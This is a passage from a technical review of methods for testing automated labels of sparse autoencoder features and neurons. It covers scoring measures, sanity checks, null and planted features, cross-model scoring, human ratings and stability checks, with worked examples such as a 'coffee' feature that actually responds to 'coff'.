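| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. Checking a label by reading it next to the top-activating examples measures only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues applied two sanity checks to 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They started from inputs that people had already marked as fitting or not fitting a neuron's correct label. The missing labels test removed half of the "fits" marks at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test added "fits" marks to other inputs at random until there were twice as many, as if the label were too broad. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. A measure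 passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall), AUPRC (which summarises precision at every level of recall) |
| Too kind to broad labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-activating and random inputs |
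| Too kind to narrow labels | Precision, difference in average activation, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation (with either choice of inputs) |
| Unclear | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

The "inverse" measures swap the roles of the label and the feature, and WPMI measures how much the two have in common.

Most of the failures come from features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 out of a million passages, and a label fits those passages plus 1,000 others. The label's precision is 0.5. But the extra passages make up 0.1 percent of the inactive ones, so a test with 100 active and 100 randomly chosen inactive passages will usually include none of them. The label's expected score is 0.9995, compared with 1 for the correct label. Detection tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages have this problem because their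 score amounts to balanced accuracy. On real neurons, balanced accuracy fell by the required amount in only 54 percent of the extra labels tests.

OpenAI's original simulation score has a similar weakness. It is a correlation, which passes both tests on a random sample of inputs, but OpenAI calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Oversampling the top passages makes the correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure identified the correct labels of neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the mixture.

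A measure that passes the sanity checks can still be unreliable in practice. In those checks, people had already decided which inputs fitted the label, but most tests of published labels use a language model to classify the inputs. If that model misreads the label in the same way as the explainer, a better formula won't correct the mistake.

### Non-examples that come close

A test can also catch overly broad labels by using inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They found that existing labels tended to be too broad, and that these similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods. They also reported better labels from an explainer that revises its answer repeatedly and splits it into components, so that it can describe a feature with several meanings.

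The choice of inactive passages can change a score a lot. In the earlier example, a label that fits every active passage and 10 percent of random inactive ones scored 0.95 on detection. If the inactive passages were similar enough to the active ones that the label fitted 80 percent of them, the score would fall to 0.60, even though the feature and the label were the same. Scores from the two kinds of test therefore aren't comparable.

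Another approach is to write texts designed to show that a label is wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried this on features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the setting. For the remaining features, they used a language model to help construct other non-reasoning texts that activated them, and to rewrite passages of reasoning so that the features were no longer active.

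Here the familiar concept, reasoning, came from the researchers' method of choosing features, which compared reasoning text with other text. Words such as "therefore" are more common in reasoning, so a feature that responds only to such words can look like a reasoning feature on ordinary text. The conference version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that autoencoders can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. Researchers can tell whether a feature responds to the cue or to reasoning by inserting the cue into text that contains no reasoning. A larger sample of ordinary text might never distinguish the two.

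### One label for many features

All these tests examine one feature at a time, so they can't show whether its label would fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often labels were shared among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

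McCann measures how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to:

information = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*ₐ / *N*) log₂ *n*ₐ

where *N* is the number of features and *n*ₐ is the number that have label *a*. If four features share two labels equally, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The label rules out half of the features and leaves two candidates. In McCann's data, identifying a feature takes 9.5 bits and the labels supply 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to about seven remaining candidates.

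These numbers probably overstate the problem. The collection covers a narrow range of grammar, and its most common labels are nearly all about nouns, verbs and pronouns. It also combines features from different layers and two models. The "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers, and nobody expects a short label to identify a layer. On the other hand, McCann matched only labels with identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) counted as different.

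Comparing features within one layer is more informative. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined five features from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it best, such as "barista" and "latte art" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own terms, relative to the other features. Only two of the five did. The terms were hand-picked and some were odd ("bitter comfort"), but the differences in the labels' wording revealed little about how the features differed.

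A shared label alone is not evidence of projection, since "plural nouns" may be true of all 101 features. The experts' notes include details that the short labels left out. Some of these features were active in algebra or scientific writing, and one note on a feature's typical sentence position included the comment "not sure if spurious". An explainer that has to keep its labels short may similarly drop the specific part of a pattern and keep the familiar part.

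McCann proposes two remedies but tests neither on real labels. The first divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would lower the score of a correct label that many features share, and it might encourage projection, because an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding an invented detail. The second, discrimination scoring, finds the features most similar to the one being labelled. A scorer then sees one text that activates only the labelled feature and another that activates only the similar one, and judges which text fits the label better. A label that suits both features equally would score about 0.5. An invented detail wouldn't raise the score unless it happened to match a real difference between the features.

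### New texts that resemble the old ones

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. This is closer to precision than to recall as defined above, despite the name, because it measures how often a text with the apparent pattern activates the feature.

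The test covered 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 were active on at most a fifth of the new passages.

To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate a feature with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones. They rated how well each passage matched the feature's examples without knowing which kind it was. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages and 83 percent of the genuine ones "indistinguishable" from the examples.

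A label can score 0.9 even when many texts that seem to fit it leave the feature inactive. The label test came from SAEBench, and its ten random passages per feature will rarely include one that fits a specific label, so the test has almost no chance of detecting low precision.

Low sensitivity has at least two possible causes. The autoencoder may have divided a concept among several features, so that a mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead. Wider autoencoders, which have more specialised features, did have lower average sensitivity (0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features, against 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000). Or GPT-4.1 mini and the human raters may all have missed the real pattern. In the radio example, a new passage about antennas might look like a match but leave a "sta" feature inactive. The study wasn't designed to separate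 these causes.

In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the prompt alongside the examples, and the new passages activated the features less often. They think this was because some labels were too general and imprecise. With the labels added, the model writing the passages apparently followed the pattern less closely than it could from the examples alone.

The study also covered only features that were active often enough and still responded to shortened passages, which excluded 79 percent of the features in its widest autoencoder.

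### Labels based on what a feature does

A feature can also affect what the model writes, and researchers can label it from that evidence. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of doing this with the usual top-activating examples. The first multiplies the feature's direction *v* by the matrix *W* that the model uses to score every possible next token:

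token scores = *W* × LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is a step in which the model rescales its activations. The explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. For the second method, the researchers turn the feature up while the model reads random texts and give the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

Each label went through two tests, one of the feature's inputs and one of its outputs. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, one that the model wrote with the feature turned up and two that it wrote with other features turned up. The judge then chose the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing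 correctly.

Labels based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, the judge chose correctly for 49 percent of labels based on inputs and 57 percent of those based on token scores. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

A label can accurately describe the inputs that activate a feature but miss the feature's effect on the model's output, or the reverse. One feature was active in texts about business competition and made the model more likely to write about war. Together these suggest that the feature is related to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label about business competition would be true of the inputs, but someone who relied on it when turning the feature up wouldn't expect the model to write about war.

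Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear connection for 13 percent. For another 23 percent, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 23 percent, the output label was a more general version of the input label. Agreement between the two labels is fairly good evidence, because the token scores don't depend on the passages. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since a feature may respond to one thing and promote another.

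An explainer can also project a concept onto a list of tokens. In one of the unrelated pairs, the input label was about "notable locations, organizations, or events" and the output label about "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization", both "in various contexts". Both labels read like catch-alls, even though the comparison included only labels that had passed both tests. A meaningless label could pass the input test up to half the time and the output test a third of the time, so about one in six might pass both by luck.

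Researchers can skip the explainer and read the tokens directly. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate from the weights which tokens should activate a feature and which it should promote. One Gemma feature promotes tokens including "freezer", "ice" and "cold". Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exc", which are plainly related by spelling. An explainer might have turned that second list into a topic, but the list itself adds no interpretation.

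Liu and Deng switched off features with a clear token pattern and confirmed that they affected the predicted tokens. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the score of the feature's top token changed more than when they switched off a comparable feature without a clear pattern. But only about a quarter of the Gemma features had a clear pattern by their criteria, which depend on thresholds they chose. For the rest, a list of tokens doesn't provide an obvious label.

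### Coffee and coffins

Feature 30028 in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a paragraph about coffee shops followed by one about coffins, and the feature was active on "coff" in both.

They then had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral at which "five people lowered the". Llama normally wrote "coffin", but with the feature turned down it wrote "casket". The meaning stayed the same and the letters changed, which is what we would expect if the feature is about the letters. Turning down a feature about coffee should have had no effect.

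Suppose that 98 percent of the passages that activate the feature mention coffee, the other 2 percent mention coffins, and every passage about coffee activates the feature. These numbers are invented, but coffee is certainly the more common subject. On the other tests, the label would then have a recall of 0.98, a precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.98, and it would score 0.99 on detection with a perfect scorer. It would therefore score almost perfectly on the measures that passed the sanity checks.

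Close non-examples wouldn't help much either. A passage about tea resembles the active ones, but the feature would be inactive on it, as expected from the label. New passages written from the label or the examples would nearly all contain the word "coffee" and so activate the feature. Someone would find the mistake only by thinking to test passages about coffins, which have no apparent connection to the label.

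Steering can mislead in the same way. Ronge and colleagues turned up a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", and the model completed "A country in North Africa is called" with "Morocco" instead of "Algeria". Anyone testing the label would have taken this as confirmation. But the feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and turning it up made the model continue "My day starts" with "in the morning" instead of "with a cup of coffee".

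Other mistakes are easier to find. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It responded to words after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison". Many texts about coffee contain neither phrase, so new texts written from this label would soon reveal a problem. This test catches a wrong topic only if people can write about the topic without including whatever activates the feature. It would probably miss a feature that responds to the word "coffee" but is labelled as responding to the topic, because texts about coffee almost always contain the word.

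As with the "terrestrial" label, the explainer may have received only passages that fit its interpretation, so these cases don't show that it projected a concept. It labeled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", which suggests that an explainer will mention coffins when they appear in its examples. But the label still described two subjects and omitted the letters the words share. The explainer seems to favor meaning over spelling, though one label is weak evidence.

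Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong and didn't estimate how often it does. They also describe features whose labels held up, including one for regret and sadness that made the model's stories more sorrowful when amplified.

### Which test exposes which mistake

The tests differ most in how they would deal with three of the routes by which expectations enter a label:

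| Test | Familiar but wrong topic | Over-broad label | Habit shared by explainer and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with random inactive passages | Only if the topic and the real pattern often occur apart | Rarely, if the feature is seldom active | No |
| Close non-examples | Yes, if they share the topic but lack the real pattern | Yes | Only with a different scorer |
| New texts written from the label | Yes, if the topic can appear without the real pattern | Yes | Only with a different writer |
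| Discrimination scoring (proposed) | Sometimes | Yes, if a similar feature fits too | Only with a different scorer |
| Inserting or removing a suspected cue | Yes, if the tester suspects the right cue | Sometimes | Yes |
| Effect on output | Yes, with prompts where the two explanations predict different words | Sometimes | Yes, if nobody has to interpret the label |

A label that is too broad is the easiest to catch, because a tester can tell from the label which texts to try. If it says "animals", the tester can try a text about bears. To catch a label that is too narrow, a tester also needs texts on subjects outside the label. For example, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as being about climate change that was active on 97 percent of all tokens, so texts written from that label would nearly always activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on newly written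 texts generally favour labels that are too narrow.

To detect that a label names the wrong topic, a tester needs a rival explanation. For example, a feature labeled "coffee" might actually respond to the letters "coff". Close non-examples chosen for similar meaning can show that the topic isn't enough to activate the feature, but they include only inactive texts, so they can't show that "coffin" activates it too. A better test set would include passages about coffee that use only words such as "espresso", and passages about coffins. A topic feature would activate only on the coffee passages, and a spelling feature only on the coffin passages.

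Habits shared by the model that writes a label and the model that judges it are the hardest to detect, because changing the formula or adding passages still leaves the same kind of reader. Even in the output test, GPT-4o mini judged many labels it had written itself. People aren't a complete safeguard either, since the raters who couldn't tell failed passages from real ones may have been looking for the same kind of meaning as GPT-4.1 mini. Liu and Deng's check on switching features off avoids the problem by comparing token scores directly. Ronge and colleagues' funeral sentence comes close to avoiding it, since the reader only has to notice that "casket" has replaced "coffin".

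## Controls that separate evidence from expectation

Controls reduce or measure the influence of the explainer's expectations across the whole labelling procedure, whereas tests of finished labels catch mistakes one label at a time. Psychologists have tried some controls on people, and the results suggest which are worth copying.

### What helps people

The simplest control is a warning. Watts and colleagues describe studies in which researchers explained a bias to people and told them not to let it influence their decisions. These warnings did little to reduce biases such as hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along. In 2015 Watts and colleagues knew of no similar research on illusory correlation, so warnings might work better against that bias.

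Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help either. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) had 200 people play doctors who could give an invented medicine to any of 30 patients. Patients had a 70 percent chance of recovery with or without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 out of 100. Some participants could earn a £2 bonus, which shrank by two pence for every point they rated the medicine above 0. The bonus made no detectable difference to the ratings, even in a second experiment where participants learned about it before the first patient. In a third experiment, instructions on how to judge whether one thing causes another reduced the illusion, but only under conditions that usually make it strong.

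In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a longer version of such instructions with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. Instructors first persuaded pupils that a metal ring improved their physical and mental performance. They then revealed the trick and taught the pupils to compare what happens with and without a supposed cause. Other classes had a workshop on astronomy and space travel instead. The trained pupils had a clearly weaker illusion that a useless drug worked, and the benefit was still there six months later.

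Training like this could simply make people doubt everything. In an earlier study of 62 students, *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia and colleagues (2013) checked for this by including a drug that worked. Trained and untrained students both judged it accurately.

Comparing outcomes with and without the supposed cause seems to be what weakens a causal illusion. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, illusions weakened after repeated testing, apparently not because of longer practice. One possible reason is that in each test participants estimated the recovery rate both with and without the drug.

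Language models may not respond as pupils do, but a prompt that includes passages where the feature is inactive gives the explainer something to compare, which a warning not to over-interpret does not.

### Inactive passages and permission to find nothing

Inactive passages fill in the column of the four-fold table that top-activating examples leave out, so they address the selection bias. The main drawback is a longer prompt, about twice as long if the explainer gets forty inactive passages with its forty active ones. Researchers already use this control on feature labels, as in the prompt for dense embeddings described earlier.

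The inactive passages have to be a fair comparison. Martínez and colleagues taught this with the example of a fertiliser that farmers use in rainy Bilbao but not in the Sahara. The plants in Bilbao grow better, but the rain could explain that without the fertiliser having any effect. Similarly, if a feature is active on contracts and all the inactive passages are computer code, almost any label about formal prose will seem to fit. Contracts on which the feature is inactive would be more informative, because close non-examples make better tests. A prompt could also ask the explainer to estimate what share of the active passages fit its label and what share of the inactive ones do. This suggestion comes only from research on people, but it would add just one sentence to the prompt.

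Another easy addition to the prompt is the option to answer "no pattern", which removes the assumption that there is something to find. Ishikawa and colleagues found that this made most models much more likely to call a random number series random.

Letting an explainer model say that it sees no clear pattern may help less with feature labels. Van der Ben and colleagues gave their model this option, but the model didn't use it in any of the labels they printed, perhaps because all of those features had clear patterns. To test whether the option works, researchers need some features that they know have no pattern.

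### Null features

Statisticians have a similar problem with graphs. An analyst may see a trend or cluster that is due only to chance, and nobody can list in advance every pattern an analyst might notice. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes showing analysts plots of data with no structure and recording what they report.

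Shuffling the data is one way to make null plots. To test whether housing costs more in American cities with milder climates, Buja and colleagues keep all the climate scores and housing costs but pair them at random. Each null plot has the same values on both axes as the real plot, but no link between them.

In a procedure called "the Rorschach", an analyst looks at a series of null plots and reports any discoveries. Every discovery in a null plot is false, so the share of these plots in which the analyst reports one is the analyst's false-alarm rate. Analysts who knew that every plot was null might stop looking carefully, so a program can insert the plot of the real data with a known probability. The false-alarm rate applies only to that analyst and that kind of data.

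The second procedure is a line-up, in which the analyst sees the real plot among 19 null plots and picks the one that looks most different. If the real plot has no structure, the chance of picking it is 1 in 20, so a correct choice gives a *p*-value of 0.05. More viewers can strengthen the result. If two of five pick the real plot, the probability of at least that many doing so by chance is about 0.02. This assumes that their choices are independent, so each viewer should get new null plots. In a shared set, the real plot might happen to look odd and attract everyone.

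Researchers can adapt both procedures to labels. For the Rorschach, they mix null features with real ones and count how often the explainer names a pattern in the null ones. For the line-up, a judge reads a label and 20 sets of passages. One set contains new passages that activate the labelled feature, and the others come from null features. If the label conveys nothing about the feature, the judge has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right set.

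The Rorschach measures the combined effect of the explainer's priors and the prompt when there is nothing to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test with people, mixing sets of random sentences with sets of top-activating sentences for BERT. The line-up exposes labels that would fit almost anything, but neither procedure stops the explainer from projecting familiar concepts onto features.

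Suppose an explainer labels 1,000 real features from a language model and 200 null ones, and a label passes if it scores above some threshold on new passages. Labels pass for 600 of the real features and 30 (15 percent) of the null ones. If real features without a pattern pass as often as null features, only about 150 labels would pass even if none of the 1,000 real features had a pattern. At most about 150 of the 600 passing labels, or 25 percent, are therefore spurious.

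This limit is higher than it needs to be, because 600 labels would not have passed if no feature had a pattern. The 400 features whose labels failed give a tighter limit. Features without a pattern fail 85 percent of the time, so there can be at most about 400 / 0.85 = 471 of them. Fifteen percent of those, or 71, would pass, which is 12 percent of the passing labels. The 15 percent pass rate was measured on only 200 null features, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 21 percent, and the tighter limit anywhere from 8 to 17 percent.

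Here, a label is "spurious" only if its feature has no pattern. The label "coffee" for a feature that responds to the letters "coff" would not count, because that feature has a pattern.

A null rate of 15 percent doesn't prove that the explainer is projecting familiar concepts. On a 20-passage test with a pass mark of 13 correct answers, a scorer that only guessed would pass 13 percent of labels. Researchers should also count how often the explainer names a pattern in a null feature, regardless of the label's score.

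### Making null features realistic

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that real features without a pattern behave like null features. The passages that activate such a feature may still resemble each other, perhaps because a few odd texts activate many features, as the Snoop Dogg question did in BERT. An explainer can more easily find an apparent pattern in those passages than in a random handful. If real features without a pattern therefore pass more often than null features, both limits are too low.

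Null features should therefore copy as much as possible from real ones. Researchers can record how many tokens a real feature marks and how strongly, then transfer those marks to unrelated passages, much like shuffling the housing costs. But the marks may then fall on words no real feature would mark. Taking one marked passage from each of forty features, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem but makes the passages more varied than a real feature's would be.

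In a third method, researchers take a group of similar texts, such as questions about songs, and label a random half of them active. An explainer may well answer "questions about songs". That answer fails the test because it describes the inactive half as well as the active half. To reproduce the resemblance between a real feature's passages, researchers can choose groups whose texts are about as similar to each other as those passages are.

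*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that need no retraining, such as rotating a layer's activations at random or giving one block of the network new random weights. Several take a single run of the model or less. But they don't measure how often the explainer invents patterns. A random rotation, for example, produces arbitrary directions, which can have clear patterns of their own, as they did in BERT, so comparing a feature with them only shows whether the feature is special.

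Writing 200 null labels would cost four cents at the price Paulo and colleagues gave. Scoring adds to the cost, but most of the work is in making the null features. As with Buja and colleagues' analysts, the result holds only for the explainer, prompt and kind of text tested, so a team that changes any of these has to run the test again.

### Planted features

Researchers can test whether an explainer finds the right pattern by planting features whose correct explanation they already know. Null features can't test this because they have no pattern to find. To plant a feature, researchers choose a rule, such as "words that begin with *sta*", mark every token that matches it in a set of texts, and send the marked passages through the usual pipeline. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a subject model.

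FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same idea. It contains artificial functions that work on text or numbers, each with a description of what it does, and an explainer can choose inputs to try before it answers. An explainer that only reads forty fixed passages has a harder task, so researchers who want to test one should plant features in that explainer's own pipeline.

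If planted features include both topics and spelling rules, as suggested earlier, they can be used to measure the explainer's priors. They can also be used to check how many real patterns the explainer misses when a new prompt allows it to answer "no pattern". If it stops naming patterns in null features but also misses half of the planted ones, the prompt has only made it less willing to name any pattern.

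Planted rules are neater than real features, which respond more strongly to some inputs than others and have exceptions. Researchers can imitate these irregularities by varying the activation strengths and occasionally breaking the rule. But they can only plant rules they can describe, so this control provides little evidence about features that people have no word for.

### Different models for writing and scoring

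Using models from different families addresses habits that an explainer shares with its scorer. Paulo and colleagues, for example, had both Llama and Claude score the same feature labels. Having one model write the labels and another score them adds little work. Measuring the shared habits about doubles the work, because each of two models has to write a full set of labels and score both sets.

Suppose models A and B do this, with these invented average scores:

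| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Labels by B | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The advantage a model gets from scoring its own labels is the average of the two matching cells minus the average of the other two, or 0.78 − 0.73 = 0.05. If A writes better labels overall or B scores more harshly, both averages change equally, so the difference stays the same. Neither this comparison nor agreement among several explainers would reveal a habit that all the models share.

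### Human ratings on a sample

People can replace the scorer, which removes habits that only language models share, but paying them can be expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that having three people judge every image in a standard collection would cost about $600 per label. They reduced this to $0.72, with 90 images and two raters.

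Most of the saving comes from choosing the images well. Few images fit a specific label, so an even sample of 90 may contain none that do. The researchers instead favour images where the neuron's activation and a rough guess about the label are both far from average. The guess comes from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a picture matches a phrase. Image *x* enters the sample with probability

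*q*(*x*) ∝ |*a*(*x*) × *g*(*x*) + 0.001|

where *a* is the activation and *g* is SigLIP's guess, both in standard deviations from their averages. To keep this from skewing the result, each rating gets a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the probability under even sampling. An image that is 50 times as likely to enter the sample counts one-fiftieth as much. This matched the accuracy of even sampling with about one-thirtieth of the ratings.

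Raters also make mistakes, and rare concepts make these more serious. In a small trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, raters were wrong 13 percent of the time. Suppose a label fits 1 percent of images, and two raters both say that it fits a particular one. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

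A third yes would raise this to 0.75. Oikarinen and colleagues use this probability instead of a majority vote. With the flat 1 percent, their method did about as well as a majority vote. When they replaced the 1 percent with SigLIP's guess for each image, they needed only about a fifth as many ratings, so nearly all of this second reduction in ratings depends on using a model in the scoring again.

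Oikarinen and colleagues spent $720 comparing five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models. Linear Explanations, a method that takes a neuron's whole range of activity into account, produced the best labels, which had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations. The two methods built on large language models averaged about 0.12. The researchers suspect that these methods wrote overly specific labels partly because they focused on top-activating images.

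The winning method used SigLIP to choose its labels, so using SigLIP in the scoring could have favoured it. But the method also came first when the scoring used the flat 1 percent, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The study covers only images. A small language model could supply the guesses for text, but paid raters would cost more because reading 90 passages takes longer than glancing at 90 pictures. They may also lack the knowledge to judge technical labels.

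### A set of labels instead of one

A label may also depend on which examples happened to be in the probe dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this with the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate new samples when researchers have only one:

1. Draw a dataset of the same size from the probe dataset at random, allowing repeats.
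2. Label the neuron using the new dataset.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label appears.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Yan and colleagues ran Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect repeatedly on vision models. In ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label from Network Dissection appeared in 79 percent of runs on average. In ConvNeXt, it appeared in only 28 percent, and covering 90 percent of the runs took about seven labels per neuron. A single label for one of those ConvNeXt neurons would not show how many other labels appeared nearly as often.

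The method guarantees that the set contains the right label with at least a certain probability. If a set that covers 95 of the 100 runs doesn't contain the right label, then at least 95 runs produced a wrong label. This is very unlikely if each run has only a small chance of error.

The guarantee requires the right label to be on the list of candidates and its true score to exceed every other label's by some fixed margin. The probe dataset must be a random sample of the inputs that researchers care about. The proof also depends on the runs being independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the original sample is misleading, most runs will probably make the same mistake.

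The first assumption matters most for projection. If the list includes "coffee" but nothing about spelling, the method could return "coffee" in all 100 runs for a feature that responds to "coff". The bootstrap protects against chance in the choice of examples, but the results will still look perfectly stable if the explainer always chooses topics.

In one test of CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30 percent to the computing time, because the runs can share the recorded activations. A language model would have to write 100 new labels for each feature, and researchers would have to decide which wordings mean the same thing. The guarantee also requires a finite list of candidates, which free text doesn't have.

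### The stability check and the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive check for text features. Researchers repeat the scoring several times, varying only one part of the pipeline, and then calculate two numbers. By default they vary the random draw of passages, which takes the fewest resources and was often the least stable part.

The first number is the intraclass correlation described earlier, which should be at least 0.5. The second is the overlap between the lists of highest-scoring features from two runs, calculated by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. It should be at least twice the overlap expected by chance.

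The second threshold is easy to pass by luck. Suppose there are 250 features and each run produces a top-ten list. Two random lists would share at least one feature about a third of the time, and a single shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19, about 2.5 times the level expected by chance. Researchers should average over many pairs of runs, and five runs give ten pairs.

Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing both thresholds is a minimum condition for comparing scores but does not prove that the scores are valid. Like the bootstrap, the check addresses chance variation in the examples and would not detect a consistent preference for topics.

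Their checklist asks researchers to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- how many active examples they used and how they chose them
- how many random draws they made, with an admission if there was only one
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist requires almost no work beyond the stability check, but it omits details readers need to judge projection, including the scorer, the full prompt, whether the explainer saw inactive passages, and how often it named patterns in null features.

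### A procedure for a small budget

A team with little money can apply the cheap controls to every feature and save the expensive ones for the labels that its conclusions depend on.

1. Write a prompt that includes inactive passages from the same sources as the active ones and accepts "no pattern" as an answer.
2. Make about 200 null features and 100 planted ones, half following topics and half following spelling rules. Mix them with the real features without telling the explainer.
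3. Label everything with one model. Score the labels with a model from another family, on passages that the explainer has not seen.
4. Check the null and planted features before reading any real labels. If the explainer names patterns in many null features or describes many spelling rules as topics, change the prompt or the explainer. Then repeat the test with new null and planted features, since the revised prompt may suit the old ones too well.
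5. Label and score about 100 of the real features again with four more random draws of passages. Don't rank features by any score that fails the stability check.
6. For the few labels that matter most, have someone read the passages before seeing the label and write down a rival explanation. Test both on texts where they predict different activations, and pay for human ratings if the result is still unclear.
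7. Publish the checklist, the prompt, the scorer's name and the results for the null and planted features. In any searchable list of labels, show each label's score and mark the ones that failed.
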